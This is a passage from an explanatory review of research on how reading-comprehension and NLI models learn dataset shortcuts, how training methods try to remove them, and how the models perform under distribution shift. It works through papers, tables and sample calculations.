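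Copying a name and identifying the person therefore seem to be partly separate processes. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) found a similar division by disabling attention heads. Without the heads that copy exact tokens, models paraphrased text instead of repeating it. Disabling the heads that copy meaning made models worse at translation and synonyms, but they could still copy text word for word.

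These interventions are the strongest evidence here that LLMs use the text in their prompts, but they show little about how well they use it. Each of He and colleagues' prompts named only one person, so the model never had to choose between two people based on the information given about each. A model that picked the name nearest to the question's words would have passed, and it might have used the same layers to copy that name.

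## Why does training produce shortcuts, and can training remove them?

Models learn shortcuts, such as matching words or picking the only date in a passage, from data. Fine-tuning rewards a shortcut as much as a rule that requires reading if both give the same answers. Whether a model learns a shortcut depends on how often the shortcut works in the training data and how much easier it is to learn than a rule that requires reading.

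### How cues get into the data

The cues come from people's writing habits. For example, SQuAD crowdworkers reused the paragraph's words in their questions, and NLI crowdworkers often used "sleeping" when they wrote contradictions.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, describe the effect of such habits with a simple model. Suppose a word is equally common in questions with the answer "yes" and questions with the answer "no". A writer thinks of a question containing this word and, if the answer is "no", discards it with probability r and thinks of another. Half of the ideas are "yes" questions, which all survive, and the "no" questions that survive make up (1 − r)/2 of the ideas. The share of "yes" among the finished questions with this word is therefore

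(1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1 / (2 − r)

If the writer discards half of the "no" questions, r is 0.5 and the share is two-thirds. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the resulting data look similar, not that people write this way. Collecting more questions from the same writers leaves the share at two-thirds. Hiring more writers helps if their habits differ, but not if the instructions give them all the same idea.

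### Testing a single word

To find such words, Gardner and colleagues compare how often a word occurs with a label and how often it would do so by chance:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, which is 1/3 in NLI. Suppose "sleeping" occurs in 900 hypotheses and 400 of them are contradictions. Then p̂ is 0.444 and

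z = (0.444 − 0.333) / √(0.333 × 0.667 / 900) ≈ 7.1

If the word occurred only nine times, four of them in contradictions, p̂ would be the same but z would be 0.7, which could easily be chance. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words from the caption-based NLI data at once, so they needed a strict threshold, which works out to a z of about 5.

Many words exceeded it, including some that look harmless. "For" and "to" were the strongest signs of a neutral label, and "there" was the strongest sign of entailment. Such words also affected a trained model, ALBERT, when it was given a single word and no other text. The 50 words most strongly tied to contradiction made it 12.5 percentage points more confident in that label, on average, than the 50 words least tied to it. The difference was 14.7 points for entailment and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the words may have less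 influence in a full sentence.

Gardner and colleagues go further and argue that in a test of language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Their example is "amazing", which is more common in positive film reviews than in negative ones. A person who knows English also understands the word in a sarcastic review, so a test of that ability should not be answerable from that word alone. This standard is reasonable for a test, but a working product that sorts reviews should use the correlation.

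The test also finds only the features that someone thinks to count. In the artificial NLI data described earlier, each code letter would have a z of zero, even though pairs of letters predicted every answer. Counting single words would likewise miss lexical overlap between a question and a passage.

### Easy questions come first

In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made two versions of each of several thousand SQuAD questions to measure how shortcuts in the data affect learning. One version allowed a shortcut, and the other required the model to recognise a paraphrase. They produced the paraphrases by machine-translating English into German, then Chinese, then back into English.

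In the first dataset, the shortcut is the type of answer. One question asks when Luther graduated. The hard passage says that he entered the University of Erfurt in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506, so the model has to connect "graduate" with "received his master's degree". The easy passage omits the sentence about 1501, so 1506 is the only date left. In the second dataset, the shortcut is word matching. The hard passage contains only a paraphrase of the answer sentence, while the easy one also keeps the original, which shares most of its words with the question.

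Lai and colleagues trained BiDAF and BERT-base on mixtures with 0% to 90% easy questions. On the first dataset, BiDAF scored 69 F1 on hard questions when all its training questions were hard, but only 55 when 90% were easy. Its score on easy questions hardly changed. BERT did better overall, but its score on hard questions also fell on both datasets as the share of easy ones rose. The easy and hard versions came from the same SQuAD examples, so differences in topic or dataset size can't explain the decline. The labels were imperfect, however, as only 30 of 36 answerable hard questions in a hand-checked sample required the paraphrase.

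The models also learned the easy questions faster. On the first dataset, BERT reached 90 F1 on the easy training questions after 250 steps but needed 350 on the hard ones. When the researchers hid part of BERT's final layer from the output, 96 of its 768 units were enough for 91 F1 on the easy questions, while the hard ones required 384. When the training data mixed easy and hard questions, the gap between the scores on each widened quickly at first. With 10% easy questions, BiDAF's gap peaked at 27 points and then shrank to 24. With 90% easy questions, its score on the hard ones stayed fairly flat for the next 800 steps.

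Lai and colleagues suggest that once a model has learned the shortcut, the few remaining hard questions provide little training signal for learning anything else. We can test this explanation with a simple calculation. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of p, training on that example pushes the answer's score up in proportion to 1 − p. With 90 easy and 10 hard questions, all starting at p = 0.1, the easy questions contribute 90 × 0.9 = 81 to the total push and the hard ones contribute 9, so the model learns the shortcut first. Once p reaches 0.98 on the easy questions, they contribute 90 × 0.02 = 1.8, while the hard ones, still at p = 0.1, contribute 9.

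The hard questions therefore supply most of the push by then, but the total has fallen from 90 to about 11. Progress should be slow but possible, which would help to explain why longer training sometimes works. The model could also reduce its errors by memorising the ten hard questions.

### Which shortcuts do models prefer?

Often more than one shortcut works on the same question. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, trained BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on questions that three shortcuts could all solve: looking in the first sentence, looking in the sentence that best matched the question, and picking the only name or date of the right type. They then tested the models on questions that only one of the three could solve. On both SQuAD and Natural Questions, the models did best when the first-sentence shortcut worked.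 They also did better when one of the other two worked than when none did, so they had learned more than the first-sentence shortcut.

Shinoda and colleagues compared two shortcuts for multiple-choice questions, lexical overlap and a single word that often marks the correct option. In RACE, this word was "and" (z = 23.6). The models relied more on overlap early in training, but more on the single word by the end. The researchers suggest that attention makes repeated words easy to detect from the start, whereas a model needs hundreds of steps to learn a cue specific to one dataset.

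They also measured how easy each shortcut was to learn. They trained a model on a small part of the data, used it to predict the next part, added that part to the training data and repeated the process. The cost of each prediction is

−log₂ p(correct answer)

so an answer with probability 1/2 costs one bit and an answer with probability 1/8 costs three. A low total means that the model learned quickly. The table gives totals in thousands of bits for data where only the named shortcut worked. The totals can't be compared across datasets, because the datasets differ in size.

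| Dataset | Shortcut that works | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | First sentence | 4.65 | 4.22 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Answer type | 5.75 | 4.52 |
| Natural Questions | First sentence | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| Natural Questions | Word matching | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| Natural Questions | Answer type | 11.76 | 8.83 |
| RACE | Single word | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| RACE | Lexical overlap | 4.16 | 3.55 |

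Models usually preferred the shortcut that was easiest to learn. The exception was RoBERTa on SQuAD, which preferred the first-sentence rule even though it learned word matching more easily.

Shinoda and colleagues varied the share of training examples on which a shortcut failed. BERT did equally well on questions where the shortcut worked and questions where it failed once this share reached 70% for the first-sentence rule, 80% for the single word and 90% for lexical overlap. For word matching and answer type on SQuAD, almost no mixture closed the gap. They conclude that easily learned shortcuts need fewer counterexamples, and that counterexamples alone won't remove the others. But the two groups of questions may not be equally hard. A question whose answer lies outside the best-matching sentence could be harder for any reader, so a gap could remain even in a model that never matched words.

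### How repetition affects the timing

With more training, a model may abandon a shortcut that often fails. The small transformers that Liao and Liang trained on an artificial language eventually answered almost every question correctly, but many first spent thousands of steps ignoring the question and copying the value at a fixed distance from the end of the document. If the last update could be at any of three distances, this shortcut would be right a third of the time. In the two such cases that Liao and Liang examined, the models came within 2% of that limit before switching abruptly to looking up the value the question asked for.

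The switch generally came sooner when each document repeated the old value more often. With three repetitions, it came after about 4,200 to 6,100 steps on average, depending on the random seed. With five, it took about 1,700 to 2,700 steps, with eight about 700 to 1,200, and with 12 or 16 only about 400. With two, most models hadn't learned to look values up by the end of training. The models were learning to predict every token, not just the final answer, so each repetition probably gave them more practice at finding an earlier value.

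These models had only 26 million parameters and learned a language of four-token statements, so their step counts can't be used to predict those for an LLM trained on real text. The comparison with Lai and colleagues' mixtures is still useful, because a rule that is right a third of the time leaves most of the errors for further training to correct, while a rule that solves 90% of the questions leaves few.

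### Training against a known shortcut

If researchers know which shortcut to expect, they can take away the benefit of learning it. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a simple model that can use only the shortcut. They then train the main model together with it, multiplying the two models' probabilities:

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

Here p and b are the probabilities from the main model and the simple model, and p̂ is the combined prediction that training optimizes. This method is called a product of experts. After training, the researchers discard the simple model and use the main one.

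Suppose a premise contains every word of the hypothesis, and the simple model therefore gives entailment a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each. The main model is untrained and gives each label 1/3, so the combined prediction is the same as the simple model's. If the correct label is entailment, the gradient on the main model's score for that label has a size of only 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, compared with 0.67 if the main model trained alone. If the correct label is contradiction, the size is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The main model therefore learns mostly from the examples where the shortcut fails.

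The product can overcorrect when the main model can tell where the simple one will be wrong. In an artificial NLI test of this, the main model gave the label suggested by a random cue a probability of 22.5%, whereas ignoring the cue would have given 33%. In a more flexible version, the main model also learns a weight g(x) that multiplies log b for each example. The model often sets this weight close to zero and learns the shortcut itself, so Clark and colleagues add a penalty to discourage this. The table gives F1 scores for an updated BiDAF on SQuAD with Jia and Liang's distractor sentences and on the ordinary development set.

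| Training | One distractor | Worst of several | Ordinary SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.9 | 42.5 | 80.6 |
| Product of experts | 57.7 | 47.2 | 78.6 |
| Learned weight with penalty | 60.7 | 51.8 | 75.9 |

The best method gained nine points on the hardest test and lost almost five on ordinary SQuAD questions. Some loss is expected, since the shortcut helps on those questions. With BERT, the product method raised accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 67.9% but lowered it on MNLI from 84.2% to 83.0%. Giving less weight to examples that the simple model got right worked better, with 69.2% on HANS and 83.5% on MNLI.

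These gains depended on knowing a lot about the test. The simple model for SQuAD was built to ignore numbers and pronouns because the distractors never repeated the question's numbers or pronouns. When it used all words, the nine-point gain shrank to six. Clark and colleagues also used the test data to choose the strength of the penalty, as they acknowledge.

When nobody has identified the shortcut, a deliberately weak model can replace the simple one. Ho and colleagues describe two such methods. One stops the weak model's training early. The other, published by Sanh and colleagues in 2021, uses a model with too few parameters, on the assumption that it will learn mostly shortcuts. Lai and colleagues' results support this assumption, since BERT learned the easy questions in fewer steps and with fewer units. But a weak model will also fail on questions that are simply difficult or have a wrong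 label, and the main model would then concentrate on those too.

### Counterfactual and adversarial examples

Researchers can also change the training data so that the shortcut stops working. One way is to add counterfactual examples, which are edited texts like those in contrast sets. Gardner and colleagues show mathematically that this can remove a cue if, for each word, the edits change the label about half the time.

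Suppose 70% of the questions containing a certain word have the answer "yes". If edits elsewhere in these questions reverse half of the "yes" answers and half of the "no" answers, the share of "yes" becomes 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the word no longer predicts the answer. If the edits reverse every answer, the share falls to 30%, and the word predicts "no" as well as it used to predict "yes". Training on the originals and the reversed copies together would balance this word, but not the words that the editors added or removed.

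Real edits gave mixed results. In the edited BoolQ questions, the typical word occurred with a changed answer 43% of the time, and almost no words still predicted the answer. In a set of film reviews, the editors changed the label every time, but the edited reviews had about as many predictive words as the originals. This may be because the easiest way to reverse a review is to replace words like "amazing" with their opposites. The mathematical result also assumes that edits to different words are independent, which Gardner and colleagues admit is unrealistic for human editors.

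Training on balanced data doesn't guarantee a better model. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), cited by Gardner and colleagues, reported that adding counterfactual examples to the caption-based NLI data did not improve generalisation. The effect on ordinary test scores also varies. Training on HANS-like examples did not lower BERT's score on MNLI, but training on questions with randomly swapped names lowered its score on answerable SQuAD 2.0 questions.

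An editor usually has a particular weakness in mind. In adversarial data collection, people write questions and check whether a current model gets them wrong, which can reveal shortcuts that nobody has identified. Ho and colleagues note that human-written examples are more varied than automatic ones, but cost more and introduce artefacts of their own. The shortcuts that writers find are also those of the model they were trying to fool. ANLI was written this way and probably contains fewer cues than MNLI. That makes it a better test, but it doesn't show that training on such data produces a model that reads better.

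One filtering method selects existing examples on which a model's predictions keep changing during training. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer words that predict the label in this subset of the caption-based NLI data than in a random sample of the same size, and earlier work had found that models trained on this subset generalised better. The method doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut, but it discards most of the data.

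### Larger models and longer training

Sometimes ordinary training is enough to reduce reliance on shortcuts. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned several encoders on MNLI for up to 20 passes through the data. BERT-base scored 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8% in the original HANS study, and RoBERTa-large scored 77.1%. A BERT model without pre-training scored 49.9%, no better than guessing.

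Pre-training seems to help by letting a model learn from very few counterexamples. Tu and colleagues counted 727 MNLI examples in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it. When they removed the non-entailed examples with the most word overlap, accuracy on HANS fell, and once they had removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pre-trained models scored close to chance. Removing the same number of examples at random made no difference. Pre-training had evidently not made the models resistant to word matching in general.

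These rare examples also take longer to learn. BERT-base's accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples stopped improving after about five passes through the training data, but its accuracy on the rare ones kept rising until about the tenth. A researcher who stops training when accuracy on ordinary examples levels off will therefore miss later gains on the rare ones.

In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) compared models after one and six training passes. The table shows median accuracy over six runs on MNLI and on the lexical-overlap part of HANS.

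| Model | Passes | MNLI | Entailed pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% |

Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on overlap by the difference between the last two columns. BERT-base's reliance fell from 93.7 points to 18.5, but its average accuracy on the two kinds of pair rose only from about 50% to 53%. It had mostly stopped using the shortcut without learning a better way to classify the pairs. RoBERTa-large averaged 96% on this part of HANS.

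For reading comprehension, researchers had crowdworkers rewrite 365 SQuAD 2.0 questions to share more words with the passage without changing the meaning. They then trained small, base and large versions of ELECTRA to judge whether the passage answered a question. All three scored about 90% on answerable questions. On unanswerable ones, they scored 31.4%, 53.7% and 71.4% respectively after one pass through the training data. Five more passes added only about one point, so model size mattered more than longer training here.

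Neither remedy requires anyone to identify the shortcut, and both usually raised scores on ordinary test data too. But they require more computation, and they fail when the training data contain too few counterexamples for the difficulty of the task. PAWS tests whether a model can tell apart questions such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" In Tu and colleagues' experiments, every pre-trained model scored between 36% and 43% on PAWS, about the same as BERT without pre-training. When trained directly on examples from the two tests, the models soon reached 100% on HANS but needed nearly 12,000 examples to reach about 90% on PAWS.

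### Fine-tuning large language models

Developers train LLMs on examples of good answers, and companies may fine-tune them further on their own documents. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the training examples contain a shortcut. They trained Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on tasks that included questions about passages from QuAC. In either 10% or 90% of the training examples, the correct answer had an irrelevant feature, such as a date the question did not require.

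Shuieh and colleagues compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the correct answer, while DPO and KTO train it to favour good answers over bad ones. When the correct answers contained irrelevant dates or words, supervised fine-tuning often gave an accuracy of about 40–48%, compared with 30–34% for the other two. Shuieh and colleagues suspect that reproducing a whole answer makes the model use the passage, whereas it can tell good answers from bad ones by noticing the date. On mathematics problems, however, DPO and KTO did better.

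Raising the share of affected examples from 10% to 90% did not always lower accuracy. The clearest drop on passage questions came when the correct answer in the affected examples was always "no answer". Such examples train a model to abstain, so this drop is weak evidence of a shortcut. The comparison between methods is also uncertain because the study had no training sets without the irrelevant features. Supervised fine-tuning might have been better at these questions even without them. Larger models seemed somewhat more robust, but the researchers called this inconclusive.

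Larger model size may not help LLMs as it helps encoders, since it made little difference when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the nouns from NLI examples. Their experiment involved different cues and no fine-tuning, so it doesn't contradict Bandel and colleagues. But it suggests that a model that avoids word matching on HANS may still use other shortcuts.

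## What happens on text unlike the training data?

Most of the altered questions and passages described so far were meant to expose a weakness. Text can also differ from the training data for ordinary reasons, and researchers call any such difference distribution shift. A model fine-tuned on Wikipedia may be given product reviews, or questions typed into a search engine instead of ones a crowdworker wrote while looking at the paragraph. An editor may have reworded a passage, or the passage may have changed a great deal since the model was trained. A model that depends on shortcuts tied to its training data should do worse in these cases. A careful reader might also do worse, so interpreting a drop in performance requires knowing exactly what changed.

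### A different dataset

Sen and Saffari tested each of their five BERT-base models on all five datasets. The table shows F1, with one row for each model.

| Trained on | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 46.7 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| TriviaQA | 49.8 | 58.7 | 42.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 46.3 | 73.5 | 21.6 | 24.7 |
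| QuAC | 39.4 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 13.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.1 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 60.1 |

The model trained on a given dataset always scored highest on that dataset. The SQuAD model scored 75.6 on SQuAD and 41.1 on NewsQA, but this drop overstates the effect of unfamiliar data because NewsQA is harder even for a model trained on it. The NewsQA model scored 60.1 on NewsQA, 19.0 points above the SQuAD model. On Natural Questions, the model trained on that dataset beat the SQuAD model by 24.8 points.

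A program that always abstained would score about 50 on these SQuAD questions. Three of the four models trained on other data scored within four points of that, so they may have transferred very little. Sen and Saffari instead took the scores, which were as high as 53.5, as a sign that SQuAD is one of the easier datasets. On QuAC, the models trained on other data scored 20.2 to 21.6, hardly more than the QuAC model scored when given no question.

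To find out what made a question easy, Sen and Saffari counted how many of the five models answered it correctly and compared this count with lexical overlap, the share of the question's words that also occur in the passage. When overlap was high, more models answered the answerable questions correctly, but fewer recognised the unanswerable ones. A rule of answering when overlap is high and abstaining when it is low would produce both patterns. The result for answerable questions would be weak evidence by itself, since people may also find high-overlap questions easier. The errors on unanswerable questions are stronger evidence, although Sen and Saffari did not check whether people make them too.

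Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019), in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, ran a competition on the same problem with more varied training data. Ten teams trained models on six datasets, and the organisers tested the models on twelve others, whose passages included biomedical abstracts, children's stories and transcribed lectures. All 18 datasets used the same extractive format, and every question had an answer, so abstaining could not raise a score.

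| Model | Six familiar datasets (F1) | Twelve unfamiliar datasets (F1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 74.7 | 58.5 | 16.2 |
| BERT-large | 76.3 | 61.8 | 14.5 |
| D-Net (winner) | 84.1 | 72.5 | 11.6 |

D-Net combined two newer pre-trained models, XLNet and ERNIE 2.0. The systems that did best on the familiar datasets also did best on the unfamiliar ones, so their advantage was not specific to the training data.

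The unfamiliar datasets varied widely in difficulty. BERT-large scored 84.9 on questions generated from templates, but only 43.5 on DROP, which involves counting and arithmetic. It also scored higher on the six datasets the organisers had kept secret (66.1) than on the six they had given teams sample questions from (57.4), though it had trained on neither group. Unfamiliarity therefore can't fully explain the lower scores on unfamiliar datasets.

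### Changing only the source of the text

Different datasets have different passages, question writers and rules for marking answers, but Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) changed only the passages in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. They repeated the original SQuAD procedure on new Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Crowdworkers saw the same instructions and interface as in 2016, and the passages had the same lengths in characters. Each new test set had about 8,000 to 10,000 questions.

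The team then tested more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard, without retraining them, on these questions. For comparison, three of the researchers practised on 500 SQuAD questions and then answered about 1,000 from each test set. All scores are F1.

| Test set | Average drop, all models | BERT-large | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD 1.1 | – | 92.7 | 95.1 |
| New Wikipedia articles | 1.5 | 90.8 | 92.4 |
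| New York Times | 3.8 | 90.6 | 95.0 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 81.2 | 92.2 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 80.8 | 92.1 |

Scores dropped only slightly on new Wikipedia articles, the ranking of models hardly changed, and BERT-large's score fell less than people's did. The best models therefore did not owe much of their lead on SQuAD to a lucky fit with its test questions, even though researchers had competed on the same test set for years.

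BERT-large lost 11.9 points on Amazon reviews, while people lost 3.0. If the human loss reflects how much harder or less clear the questions were, about nine points of BERT-large's loss are unexplained. The same calculation leaves about nine points for Reddit and two for the New York Times. The human scores come from researchers who knew the task well, which makes them a demanding comparison, but that knowledge should have helped them about equally on every test set.

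This design cannot detect a shortcut that comes from how SQuAD's questions were written. The crowdworkers again wrote their questions while looking at the passage, so word matching should work on the new test sets too. A small drop in score therefore does not show that a model has stopped relying on word matching.

### Effective robustness

Models that scored higher on SQuAD lost fewer points when the text changed. On Amazon reviews, BiDAF, the weakest of three models on SQuAD, lost 21.0 points, BERT-large lost 11.9, and one version of XLNet, the strongest, lost 9.2. Researchers therefore have to account for a model's score on familiar text when judging whether it handles unfamiliar text unusually well.

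*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced a measure that does this. Researchers plot each ordinary model's score on the familiar test against its score on the unfamiliar one and fit a line through the points. If β(x) is the unfamiliar score that the line predicts for a model with a familiar score of x, the effective robustness of a model f is

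ρ(f) = s_new(f) − β(s_old(f))

where s_old and s_new are its scores on the familiar and unfamiliar tests. Suppose the line predicts that a model with 92 F1 on SQuAD will score 80 on Amazon reviews. If it scores 83, its effective robustness is 3 points. If it scores 80, it has lost 12 points but done exactly as well as expected.

A straight line often fits better after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) describes the usual one for accuracy,

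logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x))

On this scale, a rise from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, is larger than a rise from 50% to 55%. When Miller and colleagues used a similar transformation, the line explained 94% of the variation in Amazon scores, up from 89%.

Without the transformation, the slope of the Amazon line was 1.36, so an extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.4 extra points on Amazon reviews. Progress on SQuAD therefore carried over to very different text. But most of the models stayed close to the line, so several years of new designs had brought little robustness beyond what better SQuAD scores would predict. People were far above the line. They matched the top-ranked XLNet model on SQuAD, with a score of 95.1, but scored 92.1 on Amazon reviews, where XLNet scored 81.7.

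More varied training data sometimes helped. Delphi, a model trained on the six MRQA datasets, scored 88.0 on Reddit text. SpanBERT, a BERT variant whose SQuAD score was almost the same as Delphi's, scored 85.4. But many other models trained on the same six datasets gained little or no robustness.

A model can gain effective robustness without getting better, because a change in training can move it above the line by lowering its familiar score while leaving its unfamiliar score the same. The 2020 image study therefore also reported how much a change raised the unfamiliar score. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) points out that some kinds of shift don't produce a line. When Miller and colleagues ran their models on Jia and Liang's distractor sentences, the scores were more scattered than on any of the new test sets.

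The measure is also hard to apply to LLMs. The 2023 paper fits separate lines for image models trained on two different datasets, because a test that resembles one model's training data may not resemble another's. An LLM's training text may include encyclopedia articles, news, forum posts and reviews, so it is unclear which test should count as similar to the training data.

### Small edits by Wikipedia editors

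Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, replaced SQuAD passages with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history. They kept a question only if its annotated answers still appeared in the edited passage. Researchers write distractor sentences to test models, whereas most of these edits were made to improve the wording or add information, and a few were vandalism.

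The F1 scores of the 16 encoder models tested fell only slightly, by 0.2% to 1.0% of their original values on SQuAD 1.1 and by 0.4% to 1.5% on SQuAD 2.0. The largest loss on answerable SQuAD 2.0 questions was 3.06%, and many models did slightly better than before on the unanswerable ones.

To study the errors, the team took 384 SQuAD 2.0 questions that at least one model had answered correctly before the edit but not after it, and 384 that every model had answered correctly both times. The kinds of edit were similar in both groups, and the size of the edit hardly mattered, but its location did. Among the answerable questions, the sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 34.5% of the failures and 71.5% of the successes. A model that looks for the answer sentence by its wording would produce this pattern, but a reader also has more to reinterpret when that sentence changes. People could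 still answer the questions in 86% of the 210 failures that the team checked, so most of the errors were due to the models.

Wu and colleagues then asked whether LLMs would fail on the same questions. They searched for passage pairs that caused as many encoder failures as possible, which produced sets of 234 questions from SQuAD 1.1 and 442 from SQuAD 2.0. All the LLMs did worse on the edited passages. On the SQuAD 1.1 set, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 85.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 87.6% to 73.9%.

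Adding names to a list can introduce a distractor. One question asks which CEO of Goldman Sachs attended the University of Chicago, and the passage lists Jon Corzine among the graduates. A later version of the passage adds many more names, including a former chief operating officer of Goldman Sachs who was the CEO of another firm. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B both changed their answer to him. He matches both "CEO" and "Goldman Sachs", but he was not the CEO of Goldman Sachs.

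The failures carry over to LLMs, but these drops don't show how often LLMs fail on edited text, because the researchers chose the questions for their difficulty. On the full sets of edited passages, the scores of most of the LLMs they tested changed by about 1% or less. Some of the edits may also have made questions unanswerable or ambiguous, which apparently happened in 14% of the checked failures. If a similar share of the 234 questions had this problem, it could account for much of GPT-4o's seven-point loss.

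On harder datasets, the losses were larger even without this selection. Thirteen LLMs lost an average of 3.9% of their accuracy on BoolQ, 4.7% on HotpotQA and 22.2% on DROP. The DROP figure may be too high, because an edit that corrects one number can change the answer to an arithmetic question even if the old answer still appears in the passage. Wu and colleagues had people check only the SQuAD 2.0 failures, so some DROP answers counted as wrong may have been right.

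### Passages that have drifted from the training data

An LLM has probably seen some version of a Wikipedia passage during training. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) examines whether an LLM does worse when the passage in its prompt differs from that version. The paper tests eight LLMs with public training data and at most 13 billion parameters on edited passages from six datasets.

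The study used a separate model to score how similar in meaning each edited passage was to the text of the same Wikipedia article in the LLM's training data. It then sorted the passages into ten groups by similarity and calculated the LLM's accuracy in each. It excluded every question that the LLM could answer without the passage, so that memory alone could not produce a correct answer.

Accuracy generally fell as passages became less similar to the training data. The clearest example was OLMo 2 7B, which answered 71.1% of BoolQ questions correctly on the most similar passages and 12.5% on passages with a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Across all models and datasets, accuracy fell by an average of about 6.6 percentage points for every 0.1 drop in similarity, though this varied widely. The decline was much shallower on HotpotQA. Asking the models to reason before answering did not eliminate the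 overall decline.

BoolQ has yes/no questions, so 12.5% is far worse than guessing. This is probably because the researchers removed the 49% of questions that OLMo 2 7B had answered correctly without the passage. Its answer without the passage was wrong on every remaining question, so a model that ignored the passage and repeated that answer would score zero. The prompt also allowed "unanswerable", which would count as wrong. The low score therefore suggests that the model either repeated its original answer or declined to answer, but accuracy alone doesn't show which.

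To check whether heavy editing had damaged the passages, the researchers had people answer equal numbers of questions from each similarity group in four of the datasets. Human accuracy did not consistently fall as similarity decreased, so missing answers or poor writing are unlikely to have caused the whole decline.

However, each similarity group contained different questions about different articles. The most heavily changed passages may cover more complicated subjects or differ in length. Comparing the same question across several versions of its passage would remove this problem. An even better test would give the same passages and questions to two models trained on Wikipedia copies from different years. If familiarity matters, each model should do better on the passages closer to the copy it was trained on.

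The study also covers text that differs from the training data, not just recent text, because an edit history includes old versions as well as new ones. The LLMs that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested did very well on intact, cue-free examples from Wikipedia pages that none of them had seen. Those examples were short NLI pairs rather than long passages, but they show that newer models can handle new text well.

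### What else could lower the score?

Besides shortcuts, the most obvious explanation for lower scores on new text is that the questions are harder. Miller and colleagues tested this by grouping questions by answer type, such as a person or a number. They calculated each model's SQuAD score for each type, then reweighted the scores to match the mix of types in the new test set. For example, a model that scores 100 on one type and 75 on another would average 87.5 if the types were equally common, but 82.5 if the first type made up only 30% of the questions.

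This predicted a loss of only two to three points on Reddit, but the models lost 14.0. Grouping questions by how far their grammar differed from that of the answer sentence predicted a loss of 1.9 points, and grouping them by the kind of reasoning required predicted almost none. In hand-checked samples, 16.7% of both the New York Times and Amazon questions required reasoning across sentences, compared with 8.9% for SQuAD, yet the drop on Amazon was more than four times the drop on the New York Times. The method assumes that a model does equally well on a given type of question in Wikipedia and in Reddit posts, so it would miss difficulties such as slang or sarcasm. The human scores reflect those difficulties too, so they are the better check.

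Annotation rules can lower a score even when the model finds the right place in the text. In Sen and Saffari's data, answers average three words in SQuAD and 14 in QuAC. If a SQuAD model returns three of the 14 correct words, its precision is 1, its recall is 3/14 and its F1 is about 0.35. Something similar may have happened to the top-ranked XLNet model on the New York Times questions. It lost nearly 40 points of exact match but only about 10 of F1, which suggests that many of its answers were nearly right but started or ended in the wrong place. Another version of XLNet lost only 2.2 points of F1.

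Repeating the same annotation procedure, as Miller and colleagues did, largely removes this cause. Another approach is to train the model on a few examples from the new dataset, which should be enough to teach it the format. Fisch and colleagues did this with BERT-large on six of the unfamiliar datasets, using between 674 and 2,948 questions from each, and its average F1 rose from 57.4 to 62.0. Differences in format therefore probably explain some of BERT's difficulty with these datasets, but not most of it. The extra training could also have taught BERT the datasets' shortcuts, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of format alone.

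Missing knowledge is harder to separate from shortcuts. BERT was pre-trained on books and Wikipedia, whereas the people in Miller and colleagues' study had presumably read plenty of online reviews. About a fifth of the Reddit and Amazon questions required world knowledge to connect their wording with the passage, compared with 8.3% of SQuAD questions. A model that hasn't learned that two product terms mean the same thing will fail a question that depends on it, even if the model uses context rather than a shortcut. Researchers could test this by giving BERT more pre-training on reviews, without any questions, before the usual fine-tuning on SQuAD. If the drop in performance disappeared, unfamiliar language would be the likely cause.

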